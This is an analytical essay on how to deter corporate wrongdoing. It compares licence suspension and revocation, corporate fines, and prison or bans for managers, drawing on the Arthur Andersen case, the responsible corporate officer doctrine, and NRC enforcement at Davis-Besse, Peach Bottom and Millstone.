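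Only part of this carries over to companies. A police officer can measure a driver's blood alcohol in minutes, while a regulator may need months to understand a fault in a factory. Suspending one driver inconveniences few other people, so officials can do it routinely. The driver who made the decision bears the loss, whereas a company's loss is spread over many people who had no part in the decision. The studies therefore support quick, temporary suspensions of companies' licences. They give little support to revocation after a long hearing, which is more like the suspensions that came after conviction and had no effect.

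### Lenders, customers and the criminal label

A suspension may also frighten the customers, suppliers and lenders a firm depends on. In *Does Conviction Matter?*, Alexander and Arlen (2018) explained that news of a crime damages a company's business when these groups learn that dealing with the firm is riskier than they had thought. Customers then pay less and lenders charge more. Alexander and Arlen concluded that a guilty plea does no more of this damage than a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but do not seek a conviction as long as the firm keeps to agreed terms. Both can reveal the same facts and impose the same reforms.

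Buell (2022), in *A Restatement of Corporate Criminal Liability's Theory and Research Agenda*, puts more weight on the criminal label. He thinks the best argument for convicting companies is that conviction may have a unique effect on their reputations, though he regards much about that effect as unresolved. Hamdani and Klement describe firms that behaved as if they feared indictment, giving up the confidentiality of their legal advice and helping to prosecute their own executives to avoid it. But a convicted firm can also lose its licences, so this behaviour does not show whether the firms feared the label or the loss of their licences.

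If Alexander and Arlen are right, a suspension should alarm lenders even without a criminal label. Lenders learn that the regulator considers the firm dangerous, and the firm loses the income that would have repaid its loans.

### A sanction that can fall only once

Hamdani and Klement make the most serious objection to relying on the threat of closure. A regulator can close a firm only once, so a firm that expects to close anyway has little reason to prevent a second violation. In their example, a firm has assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit fraud unless the firm prevents it. Moderate monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of stopping each fraud, and extensive monitoring has a 50 per cent chance. The authorities detect every fraud that occurs. The table shows the firm's expected loss under three rules.

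| Rule | Moderate monitoring | Extensive monitoring | Saving from extensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fraud closes the firm | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Each fraud brings a fine of 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| The firm closes only if both employees commit fraud | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If extensive monitoring costs 25 more than moderate monitoring, the firm will pay for it under either of the two milder rules but not under the harshest one. Under the harshest rule, the firm would still be closed three times out of four even with extensive monitoring, so the extra monitoring reduces the risk of closure too little to justify its cost.

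The same logic applies to partners who own a firm together. Hamdani and Klement imagine two lawyers who would each lose 80 if their firm collapsed, and a 90 per cent chance that any offence causes the collapse. A lawyer who trusts her partner expects to lose 72 by offending, so she would not offend for a gain of 30. If she is sure that her partner is already offending, her own offence adds only 7.2 to her expected loss, so she would offend for the same gain.

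In Hamdani and Klement's model, closure can deter less than fines, but it remains a powerful threat when the chance of conviction is fairly low. The model assumes that the individuals face no punishment of their own. Their argument counts most against rules that end a business automatically after one offence. A regulator that fines early violations and revokes the licence only when they become widespread keeps the benefits of the two milder rules, as an enforcement pyramid is meant to do.

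A flat penalty also gives a firm no reason to limit a violation it has already decided to commit. Heyes (1998) explains in *Making Things Stick* that the size of such a violation depends on how fast the penalty rises as the violation grows. He also cites theoretical work by Livernois and McKenna in which higher pollution penalties can increase pollution, because they discourage firms from reporting honestly. A firm that expects to lose its licence for an accidental leak has a strong reason to hide the leak.

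### What destroyed Arthur Andersen

Andersen's collapse is the standard example of a conviction destroying a company. Hamdani and Klement attribute it to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule barring accounting firms convicted of a felony from auditing publicly traded companies. On the day of the verdict, the SEC (2002) announced that Andersen had agreed to stop practising before it by 31 August. The firm also lost its Texas licence that August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*. On this account, Andersen collapsed because it lost permission to work, not because of the trivial $500,000 fine.

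But much of the damage came before the verdict. Accountancy Age described the firm as already in meltdown after its indictment. Before the verdict, Andersen had announced that its rival Deloitte & Touche would hire about 2,000 of its staff, including nearly 200 partners. An audit's value depends on trust in the auditor's honesty, so clients had reason to leave a firm accused of shredding evidence, even if it could still sign accounts. The SEC's bar may have finished off a firm that was already failing.

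The case also fits poorly with the deterrence argument, because the prospect of losing the right to audit did not stop Andersen's staff from destroying the documents or make the firm settle. According to Buell's account, as summarised in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, prosecutors offered a deferred prosecution agreement both before and after the indictment. Andersen refused both times and demanded that the government clear it of wrongdoing.

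Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from his draft. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. The remaining four had failed, but Markoff attributed none of the failures to the conviction.

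The sample excludes Andersen because it was a partnership. It also leaves out companies that prosecutors spared because a conviction might have ruined them. KPMG, another large accounting firm, avoided charges over its tax shelters and so avoided the risk of collapsing as Andersen did. Even if the 51 were a random sample, finding no such failures among them would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

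Markoff's results show that companies often survive a conviction by itself. He suggested that prosecutors reserve deferred prosecution agreements for cases where a conviction would threaten a company's core business. An auditor barred from auditing has lost its core business, while a convicted manufacturer may still have factories, customers and permits. This fits the view that the licence matters more than the conviction, although Andersen is only one case and had also lost its reputation.

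### An empty threat, and who pays for a real one

Officials often prevent the loss of a licence when it would do serious damage. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center summarises an article about four international banks that pleaded guilty to manipulating foreign exchange rates. The government made "significant efforts to blunt the effects" of the convictions, and none of the banks became subject to rules that would have restricted its American business. Alexander and Arlen explain that most federal agencies can exempt a firm from a supposedly mandatory ban, and that prosecutors can arrange for the conviction to fall on an affiliate whose ban would do little harm. A large bank that has seen this will put a low value on *p*, however high *f* is.

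The exemptions exist partly because closure hurts people who did nothing wrong. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs at Andersen. Its clients needed new auditors at short notice, and the SEC let companies file unaudited accounts on time if audited ones followed within 60 days. In Becker's framework, such harm counts against the punishment. A fine moves money from the offender to the public and destroys little, whereas revocation can destroy a working business. If a firm can pay a fine large enough to deter it, the fine achieves the same result with less harm.

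Wrongly revoking a licence can also do lasting harm. Regulators can revoke a licence on weaker proof than a conviction requires, which makes the sanction easier to use but also makes mistakes more likely. Heyes considers the risk of punishing the innocent one of the main reasons courts and legislators refuse to let agencies impose draconian penalties. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, when the firm's auditing business was already gone. A regulator can lift a mistaken suspension, but the firm may not win back the customers it lost in the meantime.

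The managers who chose to break the rules may escape the loss. If a manager has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that he is still there four years later is about 41 per cent. A revocation that takes four years is therefore more likely to fall on his successor than on him.

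## The case that managers must face prison

People who want managers to face prison argue that only a personal sentence punishes whoever decided to break the law. Once a manager changes jobs, revoking his old firm's licence no longer affects him, but prosecutors can still charge him with what he did there. A firm can often pay a manager's legal costs and sometimes his fine, which may leave an insurer or the shareholders with the bill, but nobody else can serve his prison term. Prison also carries blame, whereas a company can treat a fine as a fee for doing what it wanted.

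### Coffee's argument

The title of Coffee's *No Soul to Damn* (1981) comes from Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century judge who supposedly complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. That leaves courts with fines, and a fine large enough to deter may be more than the company can pay, a problem known as the deterrence trap. Coffee doubted that many companies could pay $100 million. The largest now can, but the problem remains for small firms, and for large ones when the harm is on the scale of Shavell's nuclear accident.

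Coffee's other argument would hold even if every firm could pay its fines. A crime with a 40 per cent risk of detection is probably a bad bet for the company, but it may still be a good bet for a division manager who has a 50 per cent chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit target. Headquarters sets the target and leaves the method to him, and the company pays the fine if the crime is detected. Coffee thought that most safety and environmental crime began with lower and middle managers in this position, while senior executives applied the pressure and avoided learning the details.

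Individuals should be easier to deter than companies, because a manager usually gains much less from the crime than the company does, and a court can imprison him however little money he has. But the threat of prison must outweigh the threat of dismissal for refusing to take part, which is often more likely. In Coffee's example, a manager can secure an arms sale only by bribing a foreign official. He has a 25 per cent chance of conviction if he pays the bribe and a 75 per cent chance of dismissal if he refuses. He considers conviction three times as bad as dismissal, so the two threats are equal (3 × 0.25 = 0.75). If the chance of conviction were 10 per cent, he would have to consider conviction seven and a half times as bad as dismissal for the threats to be equal.

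Coffee therefore wanted to punish the firm as well. If prosecutors pursued only individuals, a large firm could let a middle manager take the blame, express shock and keep the targets that had led to the crime. Prosecuting both is also cheaper, because prosecutors can use the same evidence against both and defendants implicate one another in plea bargains.

He proposed that the firm pay an "equity fine" in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares worth $10 each would pay a $100 million fine by giving 10 million new shares to a fund for crime victims. Existing shareholders would then own about 91 per cent of the company, which would still have the cash it needed to pay its workers. Senior managers would suffer too, because their stock options would lose value and the fund's shares would make a hostile takeover easier.

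### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Criminal law usually requires proof that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing, but a misdemeanour under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires no proof of intent, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization Food Drug and Cosmetic Act* (2025). Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager commits the offence by failing to prevent or correct a violation that he had the authority to stop. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the jury could not agree about a drug company but convicted its president of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the law could put the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the doctrine to the president of Acme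 Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, over insanitary conditions in a warehouse. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. Managers have a duty to look for violations and to set up measures that prevent them, but the law does not expect them to do the "objectively impossible", according to Skadden (2018). The maximum sentence is a year in prison, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007).

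Prosecutors rarely used the doctrine in the three decades after *Park*. In 2007, three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin but avoided prison. Prosecutors did not allege that the executives had personally known of the violations, according to Skadden. Four years later, three former executives of the device company Synthes received sentences of five to nine months over an illegal test of a bone cement, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Strict Liability* (2011). Three patients treated with the cement had died during surgery. The DeCosters, who owned the egg business behind a salmonella outbreak, received three months each. They argued that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for violations they knew nothing about, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, as Liskow's *U.S.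 Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* recounts.

The Park doctrine makes convictions easier to win, but it weakens the blame that is supposed to set prison apart from a fine. An executive who goes to prison for something he did not know about can seem more unlucky than guilty. The FDA's criteria for recommending these prosecutions partly restore that blame. Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine* lists the manager's position and authority among them, along with any pattern of illegal behaviour or failure to heed earlier warnings. Park had received an FDA letter about another of his warehouses before the case that gave the doctrine its name. An executive who ignores a warning letter has made a choice, and prosecuting him for it is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by escalation.

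### What managers said they would do

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, tested whether managers respond to personal sanctions. They recruited 70 people at two large manufacturers and 91 from a mailing list of people who make environmental decisions for their organisations. Each read one or two short accounts of a manager breaking the law, either by ignoring an EPA order or by releasing a toxic substance into a waterway at 200 per cent over the permitted level. The researchers randomly varied details such as the firm's finances, whether a superior had ordered the act and whether the firm had fired anyone for similar conduct. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to do the same. They also estimated how likely the manager was to be arrested or personally sued, and how much of a problem that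 would be.

In about 70 per cent of the 237 responses, the respondent saw no chance of acting as the manager did. Sixty-one people, or 38 per cent, admitted at least a slight chance in at least one case, and they were much more willing to defy an order than to release a toxin. After controlling for other factors, Simpson and colleagues found that a one-unit rise on their scale of personal legal risk was associated with 43 per cent lower odds of being willing to offend. A one-unit rise on their scale of informal sanctions was associated with 51 per cent lower odds. That scale covered losing colleagues' respect, the job and future job prospects if the firm itself discovered the offence.

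They also measured legal sanctions against the firm. These were less strongly and consistently related to willingness to offend than personal sanctions were, which supports Coffee. But the two measures were so closely correlated that neither was statistically significant when the model included both. The measure of sanctions against the firm also covered criminal, civil and regulatory action in general, so the comparison does not show how managers would weigh prison against the loss of a licence.

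The study has other weaknesses as a test of prison. Respondents estimated the legal risk themselves instead of being assigned different levels of it, and people who would never break the law may also be inclined to think that lawbreakers get caught. The legal-risk scale combined arrest with civil lawsuits. The researchers approached 48 firms, but only three agreed to take part and one of those withdrew. Legal risk was significant only among the manufacturers' staff, and informal sanctions only in the mailing-list group. Respondents answered alone, whereas companies often make such decisions in small groups. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople accepted more risk in a group than alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties.

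Sanctions deterred people less when they expected offending to help their careers, much as Coffee's account of the division manager would predict. Each extra point of expected career benefit, on a scale of 0 to 10, raised the odds of offending by 22 per cent. As informal sanctions went from low to high, the predicted probability of offending fell from 31 to 6 per cent among people who expected no career benefit, but only from 47 to 30 per cent among those who put the chance of one at 5 out of 10. Simpson had already concluded in a 2002 book that cooperation works best with most companies, but that regulators also need punishment because some managers respond mainly to what they stand to gain or lose.

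### Few prosecutions and little proof

A manager who looks at recent cases has little reason to expect prison. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) describes how executives at Magellan Diagnostics concealed a malfunction that made the company's lead tests give falsely low results. The company had to pay $42 million. In 2025 its former chief executive and chief operating officer pleaded guilty to felonies involving intent to defraud and mislead. The chief executive received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and the chief operating officer received nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. The former quality director received probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine.

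A more junior employee, a regulatory specialist at another device maker, Aesculap, was sentenced to a year in prison in 2024 for forging FDA clearance letters. The company later settled its own criminal investigation without pleading guilty. Coffee warned about this pattern, but a forged letter is also much easier to prove than an executive's knowledge of a fault.

Individual guilt is hard to prove in any large firm. The Justice Department's Yates memo, which told prosecutors to pursue individuals, stated that corporate decisions are often "diffuse" and that senior executives are often "insulated" from daily operations (Venable, 2017). In getAbstract Journal's *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee gave a similar explanation for why no executives went to prison over the 2008 financial crisis, and added that a multinational bank badly outmatches prosecutors. The responsible corporate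 officer doctrine removes the need to prove knowledge, but Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) notes that the Justice Department rarely uses it to seek prison for supervisors. A 2025 executive order now discourages prosecutions that do not require proof of intent.

Much misconduct also involves no decision to break the law, as with the overlooked hazards in Scholz's workplace-safety research. The threat of prison cannot deter a choice that nobody made, but it might lead managers to look for faults sooner. Scholz warns that liability strict enough to make the most careless firms safe will make well-run firms spend too much on safety. Personal liability could do the same, since a manager who fears prison has good reason to spend the company's money on extra precautions.

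Fear of prosecution may also discourage managers from reporting faults. A manager who reports a fault to the regulator may give prosecutors evidence against himself, and under the responsible corporate officer doctrine he cannot defend himself by showing that he had only just learned of it.

This objection is strongest when prosecutors punish the fault itself. The Magellan executives' offences included failing to tell the FDA about changes and corrections to the devices, so their case gives other managers a reason to report. If prosecutors reserved prison for concealment and left promptly reported faults to the regulator, a manager would be safer reporting than keeping quiet. But the manager would have to trust prosecutors to keep to that policy, and an agency that can only refer cases cannot promise that they will.

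### Banning the person

Personal bans are a compromise between the two positions, since they work like a revocation aimed at a manager instead of a firm. The NRC can bar someone who deliberately breaks its rules from licensed nuclear work, usually for up to five years, even if that person holds no licence. The FDA must debar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with developing, approving or regulating a drug. This ban is normally permanent and prevents the person from working in any capacity for a company that has an approved drug or is applying for approval. The Department of Health and Human Services can exclude people from federal health programmes. It excluded the three Purdue executives, and according to The Tan Sheet's *Park Doctrine Influence Could Wane In Upcoming Cases, Attorney Argues*, they lost their challenge. An appeals court later agreed that the department had the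 power to exclude them but required it to justify the length of the exclusion.

A ban answers much of Coffee's complaint about corporate fines, because it still applies when the manager changes employers and shareholders cannot bear it for him. It also threatens the job prospects that formed part of Simpson's scale of informal sanctions. Managers often lose their current job anyway, so a ban adds the loss of the next job in the industry. Simpson and colleagues cite a study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin of enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation at 788 firms, in which 93 per cent of the executives held responsible were fired.

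Bans also offer some of what supporters of licence revocation want. The NRC can impose one without a criminal conviction, and it keeps the offender out of licensed work while the plant can stay open. But FDA debarment for a felony has to wait for a conviction, with the delay and difficulty of proof that involves.

But a five-year ban damages the career of a 35-year-old engineer much more than that of a 62-year-old executive, who can retire, even though the executive probably had more power to prevent the violation. A ban also carries less blame than prison. And it doesn't change the firm's targets, so the next person in the job may face the same pressure. A regulator that relies on bans still needs a sanction against the firm.

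### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

In a family business like the DeCosters', the owner makes the decisions and would personally lose the business if it closed. In a company the size of Acme, managers make decisions without owning the business. Suppose a division manager has a 50 per cent chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his target, but a 1 per cent chance of losing his job through licence revocation if he breaks the law. The risk to the licence will hardly affect his decision. It matters far more to the directors, who can lower the target or pay for more inspections. Supporters of licence revocation rely on the directors to take the threat seriously and control the people below them. Supporters of prison doubt that the directors will, and want a manager who signs a false report to risk his own freedom.

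## Nuclear power: escalation and the cost of a shutdown

The NRC can fine a reactor's owner, shut the reactor down, revoke its licence and refer false reports to prosecutors. It has used most of these powers at three plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio. Reactors at all three stood idle for two years or more, which cost far more than any fine. Supporters of licence-based deterrence can point to those costs, but the Davis-Besse reactor had a hole in its lid and would have had to shut down under any regulator.

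### Grading the violation

The NRC considers whether a violation caused or could have caused harm, whether it hindered the agency's oversight, and whether anyone committed it deliberately or through careless disregard. It then assigns most violations outside power reactors a severity level. Level I violations have serious or potentially serious consequences, as when a safety system fails in an emergency. If the system was inoperable for an extended period, the violation is Level II, and if it was inoperable for a relatively short period, Level III. Level IV violations are more than minor but had little or no potential to cause harm. Firms must also correct minor violations, although inspectors don't normally record them. If a firm refuses to correct one within a reasonable time, the NRC treats it as more than minor.

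At power reactors, the NRC usually gives an inspection finding a colour instead. Where it can calculate the risk, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. For example, a fault that raises the yearly chance by one in 50,000 is yellow.

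Some reactor violations, including falsified records and anything wilful, also get a severity level. A power company might receive a colour for a broken pump and a severity level for an employee's lie about repairing it. Industry commenters called this double counting, according to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, but the staff kept the practice.

### From a non-cited violation to a fine

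The mildest formal response is a non-cited violation, which the inspector records in a report that the firm need not answer. It is normally available for Level IV violations and green findings if the firm has a sound system for correcting faults, logs the fault in it and restores compliance within a reasonable time. Wilful violations usually don't qualify, but one can if a junior employee acted alone and the firm reported the matter promptly and took serious remedial action.

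A notice of violation is the next step, and for Level III and above the NRC also considers a fine. In the August 2025 edition of its Enforcement Policy, the NRC set the base fine for a power reactor at $360,000 for Level I, $288,000 for Level II and $180,000 for Level III. Base fines for small medical or academic users are a twentieth of these.

For a first Level III violation in about two years that was not wilful, a reactor owner pays no fine if it fixes the fault promptly and thoroughly. Otherwise it pays $180,000. For repeated, wilful or more serious violations, the fine also depends on whether the owner found the problem itself. The owner pays nothing if it gets credit for both finding and fixing the problem, the base amount if it gets credit for only one, and double the base amount if it gets credit for neither.

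This gives firms a reason to look for their own faults. But doubling barely raises the fine for the worst reactor violations. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* gives the legal maximum as $372,240 per violation per day, barely above the Level I base. To go much higher, the NRC has to fine a firm for several days of the same violation. It may do so when the firm knew about a violation at Level III or worse and missed a clear chance to correct it.

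The NRC issues an order when it wants to stop an activity. It does not intend its fines to put a firm out of business or leave it too poor to operate safely. It seldom fines reactor owners, partly because coloured findings don't normally lead to fines unless the fault had actual consequences. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 14 proposed fines, totalling $188,000, all against users of nuclear materials such as hospitals and industrial firms. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports $203,400 in fines for 2025, again with none against a reactor licensee. Fines for everyone the NRC regulates averaged $311,400 a year from 2021 to 2025, less than the base amount for one Level I violation at one reactor.

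In 2025, 56 of the 71 escalated actions (those at Level III, white or above) were notices without a fine. The NRC considers a high share of such notices good because it suggests that licensees find and correct their own violations. The share would also be high if the regulator had become reluctant to issue fines.

### Letters and orders

A confirmatory action letter records a firm's voluntary agreement to deal with a safety concern. The NRC expects the firm to keep to the agreement and can issue an order if it does not. A confirmatory order makes such an agreement binding, and the NRC often uses one to settle a case after mediation. In July 2025, the NRC settled six apparent violations at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois this way, after an incident involving valves in the wrong position. The owner agreed to wide-ranging corrections, and in return the NRC did not cite or fine it. In 2024,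 the agency gave similar terms to Mistras Group over the apparent wilful falsification of calibration certificates for equipment used to test nuclear plants.

If the firm will not agree, the NRC can order it to change its operations, or suspend or revoke its licence. The order can take effect at once if the violation was wilful, even without an urgent danger. The staff must consult the commissioners before any action that would require weighing the dangers of running a plant against those of shutting it down.

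### What changed in February 2026

The NRC's revised Enforcement Policy took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). Most of the revision clarified existing practice. The old text contradicted itself about whether to base a fine on the amounts in force when the violation occurred or when the NRC assessed the fine, and the new text uses the date of assessment. According to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the NRC will now typically seek broader corrections in a settlement than it would expect from ordinary enforcement.

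Other changes affect how high on the scale a case starts. The staff proposed that a wilful violation by a supervisor or manager should typically be at least Level III. They also spelled out that a near miss can justify escalated enforcement without actual harm. The Commission approved the proposals with edits (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

The staff also noticed that losing a small radioactive source could cost a firm $7,000, while the lowest fine under the ordinary calculation was then $8,750. To fix this, they decided to normally charge the higher amount when a firm fails to recover the material in good time.

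The revised policy no longer describes what the colours of findings mean. The staff planned to redefine white in the inspection manuals from "low-to-moderate" significance to "low", and yellow from "substantial" to "moderate", without changing the thresholds. Some staff objected that owners would ask why a fault of low significance deserved escalated enforcement. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) shows that the agency updated both definitions in July. A 2024 law to speed up nuclear deployment and an executive order to reform the NRC may lead to more revisions, which the commissioners would have to approve.

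### The action matrix

For reactors, the NRC relies less on fines than on its action matrix, which sorts plants into five columns according to their colour-coded findings and performance indicators. The further right a plant moves, the more the NRC inspects it.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is green | Carries out only the baseline inspections |
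| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | Inspects the cause and the correction |
| 3. Degraded performance | Several white results in one area of safety, or one yellow | Inspects more widely for shared causes |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red result, several yellow, or a long stay in column 3 | Inspects the whole plant and may issue an order |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC has lost confidence that the plant can run safely | Keeps the plant shut and may suspend or revoke the licence |

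This enforcement pyramid consists mainly of inspections. Extra inspections cost the owner money because the NRC bills for its inspectors' hours and the owner has to prepare for each inspection and correct any problems found. In October 2015, weeks after the NRC moved the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to column 4, its owner Entergy announced that it would close the plant. Entergy blamed low electricity prices as well as rising costs, so the NRC's decision was at most one of several causes.

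Few reactors are now near that column. For 2025, NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of the 95 reactors in column 1 and the other five in column 2. But under the matrix the NRC can act only on problems that somebody detects, and Davis-Besse was in column 1 while acid was eating through its reactor's lid. The NRC has approved changes that cut resources for safety inspections by about 38 per cent and for security inspections by 50 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis. If inspectors then report fewer problems, it will be hard to tell whether the plants have improved or the inspectors have missed more.

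### Davis-Besse

In Davis-Besse's type of reactor, the control rods pass through nozzles in a thick steel lid. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked owners how soon they could inspect theirs. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, preferred to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December, but the company assured them that its earlier inspections had given little cause for concern. In fact, boric acid deposits had kept inspectors from seeing much of the lid. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

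In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the reactor's coolant. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running, a finding the agency's chairman disputed.

The sanctions came in almost the reverse of the order a pyramid would suggest. Within days of the discovery, the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter recording a voluntary agreement that the plant would not restart without NRC approval. The reactor stayed shut for about 25 months, until March 2004, and the shutdown was the longest and most expensive part of the case. The NRC rated the damage red in 2003 and in April 2005 proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. The legal maximum was then little more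 than $100,000 per violation per day, so the NRC could reach that total only by charging for many days.

The NRC had also passed its investigators' findings to the Justice Department. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects. The subsidiary acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. In 2025 the NRC published a notice on how it decides whether to refer suspected crimes.

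Prosecutors charged two of the plant's engineers and a contractor with deceiving the agency. A jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and the judge gave him three years' probation, including four months of home confinement, and a $7,500 fine. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. The jury acquitted the contractor. No senior executive stood trial. The NRC banned both engineers from nuclear work for five years, though its licensing board later overturned Geisen's ban.

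The outage's cost to FirstEnergy is usually put at about $600 million for repairs and replacement power, or roughly $800,000 a day. At that rate, the record civil penalty equalled the cost of about a week of the outage, and the payment to prosecutors equalled about five weeks.

### Peach Bottom and Millstone

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut both reactors at Peach Bottom immediately, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and that their supervisors had tolerated it. One reactor restarted in spring 1989 and the other late that year. The company's two most senior executives left in 1988, after an industry body criticised its management. That August, the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined more than 30 operators up to $1,000 each. The other utilities that owned shares in the plant sued over their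 losses and settled for about $131 million.

At Millstone, an engineer named George Galatis complained that the plant was moving spent fuel in ways its licence did not allow. His case made the cover of *Time* in March 1996. By the end of that month, Northeast Utilities had shut all three reactors, and the NRC found that the plant no longer matched its safety documents. The NRC required a vote of the commissioners before any reactor could restart. It also ordered the company to pay for independent checks on its corrections and on how it treated employees who raised concerns. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, and the company decided to retire the third.

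| | Peach Bottom | Millstone | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the shutdown began | NRC order | Company's decision, then NRC control over restart | Refuelling, then a confirmatory action letter |
| Time out of service | About two years, and over two and a half | Over two years, and over three; one reactor never restarted | About 25 months |
| Cost to the owners | At least the $131 million settlement | More than $1 billion by common estimates | About $600 million |
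| NRC's civil penalty | $1.25 million | $2.1 million | $5.45 million |
| Payment to settle criminal charges | None | $10 million | $28 million |
| Individuals | Small fines for operators; senior executives left | No prison sentences | Probation and home confinement; one acquittal |

Northeast Utilities paid $10 million to settle federal felony charges that included water pollution and false statements about operators' training. Each civil penalty set a record at the time, but each outage cost around a hundred times as much as the penalty or more.

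### How much of an outage is punishment

The cost of an outage includes repairs that any owner would have had to make. FirstEnergy could not have run a reactor with a hole in its lid, whatever the NRC did. It had a replacement lid from an unfinished plant in Michigan within the first year. Much of the remaining time went on other faults that the company found once it started looking, and on persuading the NRC that its managers would put safety before production. How much of the $600 million counts as punishment is a matter of judgement, but even a tenth of it, $60 million, would be well over the civil penalty and the payment to prosecutors combined.

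Peach Bottom gives clearer evidence of the cost of losing permission to operate, because the NRC ordered the plant to shut down over its staff's conduct, not the need for repairs. The company did some maintenance while the reactors were idle.

The fines may also be small partly because the outages were long. NRC policy allows the agency to reduce or waive a penalty for an old violation that a company uncovers during an extended shutdown, unless the violation was Level I or, in most cases, wilful. This encourages the company to search thoroughly, but it also means that fines and outages are not independent measures of how severely the NRC treats a plant.

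The size of the loss does not show that it deterred anyone. FirstEnergy's managers had the recent example of Millstone when they asked to keep Davis-Besse running. The electricity generated in the 47 days between the NRC's original deadline and the shutdown was worth perhaps $25 million, assuming an output of 900 megawatts and a price of $25 per megawatt-hour. An earlier shutdown would only have postponed much of that income, since the reactor had to stop for refuelling anyway. Nobody would knowingly have risked $600 million for that sum. The engineers and managers probably did not believe that the lid was badly damaged, so the threat of a long outage did not deter them.

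The cost of an outage may even have made the reactor less safe by discouraging inspection. Stopping the reactor to inspect the nozzles would have cost money immediately, whereas a crack that nobody had seen might not exist. A sanction that halts production therefore gives managers a reason not to look for faults. A company that finds faults gets a lower fine, but it still loses money while the reactor is idle. The NRC similarly weighed an uncertain danger against a certain cost to the company, and it let FirstEnergy run the reactor for more than six extra weeks.

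The deterrent also depends on who pays for replacement electricity. If a state utility commission lets the company charge its customers for it, shareholders lose much less. The NRC has no say in that decision, although it can largely determine how long the plant stays shut.

None of the three companies lost its licence as punishment, and regulators hardly ever revoke a power reactor's licence. When they do, the region loses a large source of electricity, and the fuel stays radioactive, so someone must still hold a licence to look after it. Keeping a reactor shut stops the danger just as well and leaves the owner with a reason to improve. In 2015 the NRC renewed Davis-Besse's operating licence until 2037.

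### Small users of radioactive material

The NRC has fewer reasons to hesitate before shutting down a small company that uses radioactive material. In 1986 it closed an irradiation plant in New Jersey run by Radiation Technology, whose staff had bypassed a safety device meant to keep workers out while the radiation source was exposed. A court later sentenced the company's president to prison. In January 1993 the NRC suspended the licence of Oncology Services Corporation, a cancer-treatment company in Pennsylvania, two months after a patient died because staff had left a radioactive source inside her.

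Small firms can also face enforcement for reasons unrelated to safety. The NRC's chief financial officer can issue orders against licensees that do not pay their fees, according to an earlier edition of the agency's policy (NRC, 2020). A power company is unlikely to risk a reactor over an unpaid bill, but a struggling firm with one radioactive gauge may be unable to pay.

These firms are also the ones that pay the NRC's fines. In January 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed fining Paramount Builders $9,000, the base amount for a small user's Level III violation, for using radioactive material for purposes outside its licence.

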